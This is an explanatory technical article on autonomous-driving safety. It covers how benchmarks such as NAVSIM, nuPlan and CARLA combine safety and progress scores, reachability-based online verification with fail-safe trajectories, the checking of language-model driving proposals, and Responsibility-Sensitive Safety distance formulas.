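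They added the liveness class to catch controllers that meet the safety requirements by making overly conservative decisions. A car that stayed stopped after the car ahead drove away would pass the other four classes but fail this one. Every controller they tested did well on liveness, so none had learned to stay stopped. But the requirement is weak. A car that rolled forward at walking pace once in 50 seconds would pass, so the result doesn't rule out controllers that drive much too slowly.

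The benchmark also illustrates why hard safety requirements need a different kind of evidence. Both types of controller did well on the cruise-control distance rule in the random simulations. Song and colleagues then used falsification, which searches for conditions that make a system break a rule, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. The most successful of four search methods made the conventional controller break the rule in 16 of 30 attempts. A hundred random runs can reasonably estimate an average error, but here they made the worst case look better than it was.

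A system can also complete its task unsafely, so safety needs a separate check. Tian and colleagues injected faults into simulated robot arms, for example by making one arm release an object before the other was ready to take it. In 82 valid runs the arms completed the task despite a safety violation, so a test that recorded only completion would have counted those runs as successes.

### How driving benchmarks combine the two kinds

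Researchers who want to rank driving systems need one number that covers both harm and journey quality. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of the same name, in which a system sees real sensor recordings and plans the next 4 seconds of driving. A simulator moves the ego vehicle along that plan while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The score for each scene is:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

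- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the ego vehicle is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the vehicle leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) runs from 0 to 1 and compares the distance covered with what a rule-based planner judged safely achievable.
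- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the ego vehicle, continuing at its current speed and heading, would at any point hit something within 0.9 seconds, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities all stay within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) gives these ranges and thresholds. Because the score is multiplied by the first two terms, one failure reduces it to zero, whereas the terms in the average can compensate for one another (*Driving on Registers*, 2026).

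Suppose two plans for the same scene both avoid collisions and near misses and stay on the road. The first is smooth but slow, with a progress score of 0.4, so its total score is (5 × 0.4 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.75. The second covers twice the distance but brakes too sharply for the comfort limits, so its total is (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 12 = 0.75. The totals are equal because meeting the comfort limits adds as much to the score as 0.4 of progress. If the second plan also clipped a cyclist, its total would be 0 regardless of its progress.

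The weights are a judgement. *NAVSIM* took them from an earlier competition and found that equal weights would not have changed the order of the top three entries in its own challenge. Human drivers scored about 95 out of 100 on the filtered, more difficult scenes. They lost almost all of the other points on progress, because they drove less far than the planner's estimate of how far they could safely go.

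Time to collision is an odd term to include in the weighted average, because its purpose is to prevent harm. A plan that makes full progress comfortably but comes within 0.9 seconds of a crash scores 7/12, or 0.58. A car that stays stationary throughout the scene gets the same score if it could have moved off safely and nothing threatens to hit it, because it loses only the marks for progress.

The second version of the benchmark adds two multipliers, one for driving in the correct direction and one for obeying traffic lights. *DriveWLA* (2026) gives the new formula, in which lane keeping joins the weighted average with a weight of 2 out of 16. Poor lane keeping therefore lowers the score by only a limited amount, as one would expect for a rule that drivers sometimes have good reason to break. Dauner and colleagues left traffic lights out of the first version because errors in the light labels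 often made human drivers appear to have run red lights.

Version 2 also has a filter that gives the system full marks on most terms where the recorded human scored zero. This makes sense when the human had to leave the lane to pass a parked van, but it could also give full marks to a system that broke the same rule for no reason.

### nuPlan and CARLA

The NAVSIM formula is a simplified version of the score for nuPlan, a benchmark from the driverless-car company Motional. nuPlan runs for up to 15 seconds and lets the planner revise its plan as it goes. Its score has four multipliers and four averaged terms:

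score = NC × DAC × DDC × MP × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 4·SL + 2·C) / 16

DDC is driving direction compliance and SL is speed limit compliance. According to Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, MP ("making progress") is 0 if the ego vehicle covers no more than 20% of the distance the human driver covered. This multiplier gives a parked car a score of zero whenever the human drove on. A car that covers a quarter of the human's distance avoids the zero and loses points only through the ordinary progress term.

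In nuPlan, the comfort score is zero if any one limit is exceeded, whereas the speed-limit score declines gradually as the violation grows. The purposes of these terms would suggest the reverse. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the scoring as an initial proposal, tuned by hand. The comfort limits come from recordings of expert drivers and permit braking at up to 4.05 m/s², twice the illustrative limit in the catalogue.

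CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public leaderboard with a different type of score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction penalty:

score = route completion × 1 / (1 + sum of infraction coefficients)

The coefficients include 1.0 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.7 for each collision with a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. There is no comfort term. The table compares the three scores, each out of 100, for four invented drives that are perfect apart from the fault named.

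| Drive | NAVSIM (version 1) | nuPlan | CARLA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked when it could safely go | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes the whole way but hits a pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Goes the whole way with one near miss | 58 | 69 | 100 |
| Goes the whole way with a harsh ride | 83 | 88 | 100 |

Under CARLA's formula, a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores higher than one that drives faultlessly for 40% of the route and then gets stuck. That ranking may suit a research competition whose entrants still struggle to complete routes, but it would be indefensible as a standard for public roads.

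NAVSIM's zero for a collision looks stricter, but it applies only to the scene where the collision happens, and the benchmark averages the scores of all scenes. If system A scores 0.90 in each of 1,000 scenes, while system B scores 0.92 in 990 and zero in the other 10 because of serious at-fault collisions, B averages 0.911 and ranks above A. *PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some driving models now score about 94 out of 100, which makes this problem more important because a fraction of a point can decide the ranking. Anyone using such a benchmark as evidence of safety should check the collision rate separately. A strict priority order among the rules would also prevent higher scores elsewhere from offsetting collisions, if it applied across scenes as well as within them.

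### Over-cautious driving

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* reports that participants had worked out that the best approach under the earlier rules was to complete part of the route and then make the simulation end. Those rules multiplied the score by a factor below 1 for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

Suppose a system hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route. Under the old formula, it scores 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 if it stops after two tenths and 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6, a twelfth as high, if it finishes. Under the formula introduced in March 2025, it scores 20 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 8.3 if it stops early and 100 / (1 + 10 × 0.7) = 12.5 if it finishes. When the rate of infractions is steady, driving further always raises the score under the new formula.

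The new formula makes it worthwhile for a system that keeps crashing to drive on, but only by penalizing each further crash less than the last. The first collision with a vehicle takes about 41 points off the score for a completed route, and the eleventh takes off about 1.

Driving too slowly is a subtler form of over-caution, and CARLA penalises it directly. After each quarter of the route, the leaderboard compares the ego vehicle's speed with that of nearby traffic and adds a coefficient of up to 0.4. A car that incurred the maximum every time would score 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) ≈ 38, less than it would for hitting one pedestrian. This ranking is probably an unintended result of choosing each coefficient separately and then adding them.

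Over-caution can reduce safety as well as performance, because a car that stops without reason in a fast lane endangers the people behind it. The UN duty to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic therefore serves both safety and performance. An engineer could divide it into a safety rule against stopping in dangerous places, which would need a bound, and a performance target, which would need only a good average speed.

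### Hard braking and the boundary between safety and comfort

Hard braking is uncomfortable, and it can also cause a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with another car 15 metres behind, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle brakes to a stop at 2 m/s², the following driver can avoid a collision by braking at about 2.3 m/s². If it brakes at 6 m/s² because its software has mistaken a plastic bag for a rock, the following driver would have to brake at about 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage.

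The benchmarks mostly don't measure this danger. NAVSIM and nuPlan both treat a moving vehicle that hits the ego vehicle from behind as the one at fault, so the collision term stays at 1. The system loses only its comfort marks and some progress for the needless braking. The exemption is practical for replayed vehicles, because they can't react and will drive into any car that brakes where the human driver didn't. But nuPlan uses the same definition of fault in the challenge where the vehicles behind do react. Under the UN rule that an ADS "shall not cause collisions", an investigator could well decide that the ego vehicle caused the crash in the plastic bag example.

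One solution is to write two requirements for the same quantity. A performance-derived requirement would keep ordinary braking below 2 m/s² but allow occasional breaches. A safety-derived one would be G (braking harder than 4 m/s² → collision threatened), meaning that the vehicle may brake that hard only to avoid a collision. Shinde and colleagues similarly put limits on acceleration and jerk, which help keep the vehicle stable, under safety, and the smoothness that passengers feel under comfort.

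They also suggest using comfort to flag small safety margins, because harsh manoeuvres often point to unusual situations that deserve a safety review. This is plausible, since a car that detects a hazard early can slow down gently. Frequent hard braking therefore suggests that the car is detecting hazards late, even if it has never hit anything. Li and colleagues go further and include comfort in their check of "dynamic safety", alongside collisions and red lights.

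An uncomfortable ride can indicate a safety problem, but a smooth ride doesn't show that the car is safe. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian won't brake, so the ride stays smooth until the impact.

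## How can a vehicle show that no unsafe state is reachable?

To prove that a planned manoeuvre cannot lead to a collision, a program computes where the ego vehicle will be and where other road users could be (their reachable sets), and checks that the two never overlap.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

A forward reachable set starts from the present and contains every state that a vehicle could be in at a later time t:

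R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) in X₀, and u(τ) in U at every time τ up to t }

Here x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed. X₀ is the set of states the vehicle might be in now. It contains more than one state because sensors are inexact. U is the set of possible actions u, such as all accelerations between full braking and full throttle.

Suppose the rear of a car is 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. The car is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second, its rear is between 41.0 and 46.5 metres from where the ego vehicle's bumper started. After two seconds, the range of possible positions has grown to about 22 metres, from 44.1 metres, where the car stops if it brakes as hard as it can, to 66 metres.

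The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and can also brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. To stop short of 44.1 metres, it must begin braking within 19.1 metres, which it covers in about 0.95 seconds. Checking the final positions is enough here because the ego vehicle is the faster of the two until it stops, so the gap shrinks the whole time.

A backward reachable set contains the earlier states that lead to a given outcome, such as a collision. For safety, the useful version contains the states from which no action by the ego vehicle can guarantee that it avoids the collision. In the example, if the car ahead brakes fully now, these are the combinations of position s and speed v for which s + v²/16 is more than 44.1. At 20 m/s, they include every position beyond 19.1 metres.

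X₀ accounts for measurement errors. If the distance could be wrong by 1 metre and the other car's speed by 0.5 m/s, the worst case is a car 29 metres away doing 14.5 m/s. The ego vehicle then has 0.86 seconds instead of 0.95.

### Why an over-approximation can prove safety

On real roads, with steering, bends and several vehicles, an exact reachable set is usually too hard to compute. Programs instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. Researchers who developed one such program told Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, that their simplified motion models are guaranteed to include everything a real vehicle can do.

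If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the true reachable set inside it, so the plan is proved safe. If it does contain one, the check is inconclusive, because that state may be one that no vehicle can reach.

Suppose the program assumes that the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² when it can manage only 8 m/s². The program calculates that the car will stop at 41.3 metres. A plan to begin braking after 0.8 seconds stops the ego vehicle at 41 metres, so the program proves it safe. A plan to begin after 0.9 seconds stops it at 43 metres, and the program can't verify that plan although it is safe. Underestimating the limit is dangerous. If the program assumed 6 m/s², it would approve a plan to begin braking after 1.1 seconds, and the ego vehicle would crash if the other car braked at 8 m/s².

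After a failed check, the program can compute a tighter approximation of the reachable set and try again. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) automates this refinement. In a traffic scenario with six other vehicles, the algorithm proved a planned trajectory safe after two refinements, which took 64 seconds, far too long for a moving car. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff propose starting with a quick, coarse, conservative check and refining it while computing time remains.

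### Online verification, step by step

Online verification repeats the check while the vehicle drives. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a cycle that works with any planner, including one based on machine learning:

1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory, usually a comfortable one that avoids the most likely movements of other road users.
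2. A set-based prediction computes the areas that other road users could occupy through any legal movement.
3. The program finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which an escape is still guaranteed.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes or swerves clear of all the predicted areas and ends in a state that stays safe.
5. If this succeeds, the vehicle may follow the intended trajectory up to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory attached. If not, it continues with the combination it verified in the previous cycle, including the old fail-safe trajectory.

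A proof by induction shows that this keeps the vehicle safe. The vehicle starts parked, which is safe. If it is following a verified trajectory in one cycle, in the next it either has a new verified trajectory or still has the old one, so it always has a safe plan. The vehicle need not complete an emergency manoeuvre, because it returns to normal driving as soon as it can verify a new plan.

In the example, the intended trajectory might be to carry on at 20 m/s. This plan fails a five-second check because the ego vehicle would be in the possible path of a braking car after 2.2 seconds. But the first 0.95 seconds are safe, and the program can plan a full stop to follow them. It prepares for the worst case in every cycle, but the car rarely has to act on it. If the car ahead keeps to 15 m/s, the next cycle starts from a new measurement and the deadline for braking moves later. The ego vehicle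 then has to brake only when the gap has shrunk to 10.9 metres, after 3.8 seconds.

### From the 2020 study to test drives

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already tried such checks on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The present form of the method comes from Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. They aimed for "legal safety", in which the ego vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Their program is a safety layer between the planner and the controls.

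In simulations of critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, the vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner took no account of other road users. Althoff told Tech Briefs that the layer caused no loss of driving performance.

Pek and Althoff then put the method in a BMW 7-series and ran 127 driving experiments, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the planner with one that chose speeds and swerves at random, and placed a foam car in the lane. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the obstacle, until the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another, a vehicle that existed only in the BMW's software cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. Because that vehicle was simulated, the experiment tested only planning and control.

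The researchers also measured how often the layer would interfere with normal driving. They recorded a human driving a 17 km route near Munich four times in commuter traffic, then checked the driver's inputs as if they were an intended trajectory. On the drive with the most interventions, the program could not verify the trajectory in 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%). Pek and Althoff inspected each of these cases by hand.

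| Verdict | Cause | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Justified (47) | Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| | Uncertain data about the surroundings | 18 |
| | Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 |
| Unjustified (54) | Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 |
| | Numerical failure of the optimiser | 14 |
| | A vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 |

If the drive took the average 23 minutes, the unjustified interventions add up to about 12 seconds. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Better software could remove the causes of most of these interventions. But the human stayed in control throughout, so the study doesn't show how traffic would have responded to the extra braking.

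Other groups have adopted the same pattern. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, a 2024 paper on choosing between driving behaviours, every behaviour component must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one, and a verifier checks the fail-safe trajectory against worst-case predictions. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, switch between an unverified controller and a simpler safety controller on one-tenth-scale cars. Their safety guarantee is weaker than one that covers every legal movement, because they assume that an opposing car keeps its speed and direction for a short time.

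Musau and colleagues also note that a safe switching rule is easy to design, since it can always select the safety controller. Such a rule would be safe in the same way as leaving the car parked. It is harder to design a rule that intervenes late enough for the vehicle to be useful.

### What happens after the planning horizon

The fail-safe trajectories in the BMW experiments covered five seconds. A trajectory with no collision in that time could still end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Suppose the car ahead in the example brakes fully and the ego vehicle continues at 20 m/s for 1.5 seconds. The ego vehicle is still more than 13 metres behind the other car, but it now needs 55 metres to stop and has only 44.1. If it can't swerve, it is in an inevitable collision state.

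Avoiding all such states would guarantee safety forever, but finding them means considering every manoeuvre of the ego vehicle over an unlimited time. According to Pek and Althoff, most researchers reduce the work by using a single predicted trajectory for each other road user. The result does not cover cases where a road user deviates from the prediction.

A controlled invariant set is a set of safe states in which the ego vehicle can always remain. The fail-safe trajectory only has to end there. Such sets are hard to compute in traffic because the safe region moves with the other vehicles, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set that they can compute quickly. A safe set has to be approximated from the inside, and the possible positions of other cars from the outside, so that approximation errors don't make an unsafe state count as safe.

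Their smaller set contains the states in which the ego vehicle has enough room to stop behind the vehicle ahead or swerve into the next lane. In the example, with a 0.3-second delay and 8 m/s² available in both directions, their formulas give 16.9 metres for stopping and 12.3 metres for swerving fully into a lane 3.5 metres to the side, provided that lane is free. This is why the car in the cut-in experiment could react later by swerving than by braking.

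### Barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A control barrier function replaces the search for a trajectory with a condition on the present action. It is a function h of the state that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller must always choose an action for which

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. Near the boundary h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A vehicle that starts with h ≥ 0 and always meets the condition therefore never crosses the boundary.

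For the example, treat the point at 44.1 metres as a wall and let h be the distance left over after a full stop. It is now 44.1 − 25 = 19.1 metres. Working out dh/dt gives a limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration a:

a ≤ 8 × (α h / v − 1)

If α is 0.5 per second, the vehicle has to brake immediately at about 4.2 m/s², but if α is 2 per second, it doesn't have to brake yet. A smaller α therefore makes the system intervene earlier and more gently.

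Checking the condition takes little computation, so the vehicle can do it many times a second. Finding h is harder, because the vehicle must have an action that meets the condition at every point in the safe set. The function above works only if the brakes can deliver 8 m/s². Nobody has a general method for finding such a function for a complicated road with many vehicles.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function systematically. It treats driving as a game in which the ego vehicle tries to maximise the smallest gap that ever occurs, while the other road users try to minimise it. The value of the game at each state is the gap the ego vehicle can guarantee, and the states with a negative value form the backward reachable set. In the example, the value is 19.1 metres, because the ego vehicle's best action is to brake at once and the most dangerous action the other car can take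 is also to brake at once. The solution also gives the best action in every state.

Computing the value usually requires solving a differential equation on a grid that covers all states. With 100 grid points per quantity, a grid for three quantities, such as the gap and the two speeds, has a million points, and a grid for six has a trillion. The method therefore suits small problems that engineers can solve in advance. Musau and colleagues point out that the method handles nonlinear dynamics and disturbances, but that two earlier implementations on robots were not rigorously guaranteed to finish in time.

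### Reachable sets that also obey a rule

A collision-free set may still contain illegal manoeuvres, such as overtaking on the wrong side. Programs can remove these while computing the set. At each time step, they move every piece of the set forward according to the vehicle's dynamics. They then split the pieces wherever a proposition in a traffic rule becomes true or false, for example at a lane boundary, and discard the pieces that break the rule.

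This is simple for a rule like "never be to the right of that car". A rule about order, such as "do not enter the junction until the other vehicle has passed", requires extra information in the state, like the "has stopped" marker described earlier. The program therefore translates the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of stages that records what has happened and what must still happen. *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Irani Liu and Althoff, 2023) first computes the whole reachable set and then compares it with the automaton. *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) labels each piece of the set with its automaton stage during the computation, so the program stops extending a branch as soon as it breaks the rule.

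In a test where the ego vehicle had to give way at a junction, Lercher and Althoff's program created 23 pieces instead of 163 and finished in 12 milliseconds instead of 185. In two other tests, the time fell from 37 to 11 milliseconds and from 204 to 22. The table also includes an older method without an automaton, from Irani Liu and Althoff's *Computing Specification-Compliant Reachable Sets for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles*. The computers and scenarios differ, so the times show only the general trend.

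| Method | Scenarios | Time ahead | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irani Liu and Althoff, older method | 3, each at two levels of detail | 4–4.5 s | 317–2,044 ms |
| Irani Liu and Althoff, 2023 | More than 50 | 3 s | 75% within 250 ms |
| Lercher and Althoff, 2024 | 125 recorded on a motorway | 2.4 s | 75% within 70 ms, longest 332 ms |

Dangerous situations can take less computing time than easy ones because the vehicle has fewer options left. When Irani Liu and Althoff raised the ego vehicle's initial speed in a cluttered street from 4.7 to 14.6 m/s, computing time fell from 140 to 4 milliseconds.

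The sets also help a planner find legal trajectories. In a demanding version of a motorway test, the ego vehicle had to reach a certain stretch of road within a time window and leave room for a merging car. An ordinary planner generated 3,839 trajectories that the car could drive, and 18 of them obeyed the rules. When Irani Liu and Althoff confined the planner to the computed set, all 62 of its trajectories obeyed the rules.

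An over-approximation of where other cars can go can prove that a plan is safe, but an over-approximation of the ego vehicle's own options can only prove that no legal manoeuvre exists. If the ego vehicle's set is empty, the vehicle can reject the plan or use its fail-safe trajectory. If the set is not empty, a legal manoeuvre may exist, but the set could also consist entirely of states added by the over-approximation. Lercher and Althoff therefore stress that the planner still has to check the trajectory it finds.

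### Checking a language model's decisions

Large language models can propose sensible driving actions, but they also make mistakes about physics and distances. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) filters these proposals using rule-compliant reachable sets. The system describes the traffic situation in words and prompts the model for a ranked list of actions, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". It turns each action into a temporal-logic formula, adds the traffic rules if required, and computes the reachable set. The vehicle takes the first action whose set stays non-empty over the whole planning horizon. If no action passes, it uses a fail-safe trajectory.

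On 800 recorded urban scenarios, at least one of the top three suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o passed the check in 99.8% of cases, averaged over three styles of instruction. This test used the recorded movements of the other vehicles and left out the traffic rules. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a small local model took 0.67. The program can find a safe action without a language model by checking all 12 possible combinations of actions, which was faster than waiting for either model. The language model's contribution is therefore to choose a sensible action among the safe ones.

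Lin and colleagues also compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, in a motorway simulator. Each table entry gives the range across three traffic settings, each tested in 30 runs of 30 time steps.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps using a fail-safe action | Steps free of collisions and violations (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | – | 8.0–12.3 |
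| SanDRA, most likely prediction | 73–83% | 6.5–7.3% | 10.9–15.3 |
| The same, with traffic rules | 97–100% | 25.0–26.1% | 19.9–20.3 |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 3.8–7.9% | 13.1–16.5 |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 25.8–26.9% | 20.2–20.9 |

The type of prediction mattered more than the language model. SanDRA still crashed when it considered only the most likely movements of other cars, and in the lightest traffic it crashed more often than DiLu. It never crashed with set-based prediction. Ninety runs without a collision would by themselves show only that the collision rate is below about 3.3%, with 95% confidence. The case for a lower rate depends on the proof, and therefore on whether its assumptions hold. A non-empty reachable set does not prove that a safe trajectory exists, so the guarantee has to come from the fail-safe trajectory.

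Adding the traffic rules made the vehicle brake in about a quarter of all steps and cut the distance it travelled by 16–25% under set-based prediction. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, which usually starts the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, so it must first brake to restore a legal gap. The best version still broke at least one rule in about a third of the steps.

### Does the proof apply to the real car?

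A proof about a model applies to the car only if the model's reachable set contains every state the real car can reach. Suppose the road in the worked example is wet and the ego vehicle can brake at only 5 m/s², while the car ahead has better tyres and can still brake at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle now needs 40 metres to stop and has 0.2 seconds to react instead of 0.95. A proof that assumed the ego vehicle could brake at 8 m/s² would still be mathematically correct, but it would not apply to this car.

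Engineers can choose cautious limits and test whether recorded drives stay within the model's predictions. They can also enlarge every obstacle by the car's largest deviation from its planned path, as Pek and Althoff suggest. Both measures reduce the road space the car can use, and neither helps if conditions are worse than assumed. A system that relies on such proofs therefore needs a reliable, low estimate of the car's grip.

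### What if other people break the rules?

Legal safety doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light or drifts across the centre line. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because an oncoming car on a narrow road could swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at almost any moment. A program that allowed for every physically possible movement would never let the car set off.

Pek and Althoff answer that if a collision still happens, the manufacturer can show that somebody else broke a rule. This would help in court and fits the UN duty that an ADS "shall not cause collisions". But the UN rules also require the standard of a competent and careful driver, who slows down near a child with a ball even though the child isn't allowed to run into the road. Legal safety seems too weak to meet that standard. Pek and Althoff's method does adapt its predictions when the vehicle detects someone breaking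 a rule, but this helps only if the violation is visible early enough. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rival model based on safe distances, makes different assumptions about other road users.

### Is the method too cautious or too slow?

*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) argues that reachability analysis relies on conservative assumptions that overestimate risk and make driving overly cautious. It also argues that computing with high-dimensional sets takes too much computation to do in real time in complex environments.

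Verification is still slow with detailed models, as the 64-second proof illustrates, but no longer with simplified ones. In the BMW study, prediction and fail-safe planning together averaged 36 milliseconds per check. Occasional slow runs, such as Lercher and Althoff's 332 milliseconds, do not endanger the vehicle because it can still follow its previous fail-safe trajectory.

The objection that the method is too cautious is harder to dismiss, because the predicted areas grow with every second that the program looks ahead. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentle emergency stop takes longer than a hard one, so it requires a longer prediction, which covers more of the road and causes the program to reject more plans. The paper chooses braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise. In the worked example, a vehicle limited to 4 m/s² would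 need 50 metres to stop and could no longer stop in time, so it would have needed a larger gap from the start.

The evidence on ordinary driving is fairly reassuring. The BMW study found unjustified interventions in 0.9% of checks, and without traffic rules SanDRA's set-based version travelled nearly as far as DiLu in light traffic. In the densest setting, with four lanes, it travelled 89 metres, compared with DiLu's 95. But these tests used a motorway simulator and one commuter route, so they did not cover crowded market streets, where pedestrians could legally step out almost anywhere.

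### What if the car misses something?

Every step above starts from a list of objects, and Pek and Althoff assume that the vehicle detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. If the vehicle overlooks a pedestrian, the program predicts no movement for that person and can verify a trajectory that would hit them. The 2020 study's team told Tech Briefs that its software covers motion planning and that perception and control need their own safety measures.

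Set-based methods can account for errors of known size. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, include uncertain measurements in the check, much as the worked example allowed for an error of 1 metre. A program can also assume that a vehicle might emerge at any moment from a hidden area, such as the road behind a parked lorry. But if a detector fails to recognise a person in plain view, the error has no such bound, and the program treats that patch of road as empty.

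## How is "avoid collisions" made into a requirement a vehicle can meet?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses an example to show that no vehicle can guarantee it will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can be surrounded by other cars, with nowhere to go if one swerves into it. An ADS required to stay out of such positions could not drive on public roads.

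A requirement that a vehicle can meet has to state which collisions the vehicle must prevent and what it may assume about other road users. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) start from the safety goal of avoiding collisions "at all times". They note that nobody could verify this goal for every situation, and replace it with a guarantee under stated assumptions about the vehicle's dynamics and the behaviour of other objects.

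Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of such assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move into their lane.
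3. Don't insist on your priority when somebody fails to yield.
4. Drive more cautiously where something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule becomes a minimum gap to the car in front, worked out for the worst case that RSS considers reasonable. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The ego vehicle takes some time to respond, and it happens to be accelerating during that time. It then brakes, perhaps only moderately, until it stops. The gap must be large enough that the two cars still don't touch:

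d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, w is the speed of the car in front, ρ is the response time and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The ego vehicle always brakes at b or harder, and the car in front brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The four terms are:

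- 10 metres covered at the present speed during the response time (20 × 0.5)
- 0.25 metres more because the ego vehicle is accelerating (½ × 2 × 0.5²)
- 55.1 metres to brake to a stop from 21 m/s, the speed it has reached by then (21² / 8)
- minus 25 metres, which the car in front covers while it brakes (20² / 16)

The minimum gap is 40.4 metres, or about 2 seconds of driving. If the ego vehicle is sure to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term shrinks to 36.8 metres and the minimum gap to 22.0 metres, or 1.1 seconds. If an engineer assumes 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, the ego vehicle can comply with the formula and still, in the worst case, hit the stationary car ahead at 12 m/s (44 km/h).

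The engineer can measure the ego vehicle's brakes but has to assume a value of B for the car ahead. If that car can brake at 10 m/s² and the formula assumes 8, the ego vehicle could keep its 40.4 metres and still hit it at about 6 m/s. Assuming an extremely large B would remove this risk, but it amounts to treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. The minimum gap would then be 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that normal traffic could not flow that way.

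The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. This is enough because, once the ego vehicle is the faster of the two, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a logician's introduction to the model, points out that this argument holds only if b is smaller than B. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, behind a car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s, with no response time. Their stopping distances differ by 6.25 metres, so a gap of 10 metres satisfies the formula, but the ego vehicle would hit the other car after 1.4 seconds, while both were still moving.

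### The proper response and the proof

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS calls the situation dangerous, and the ego vehicle must give a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The car in front also must not brake harder than B.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction, like the one for fail-safe trajectories. It starts with a parked car, which hasn't hit anyone from behind. While the gap is safe, there is no collision. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, because the formula defines the safe gap that way. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the argument repeats from there.

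The ego vehicle can do this calculation separately for each nearby vehicle. Each result is an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. This works because the ego vehicle has no duty to speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind. If it did, it could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

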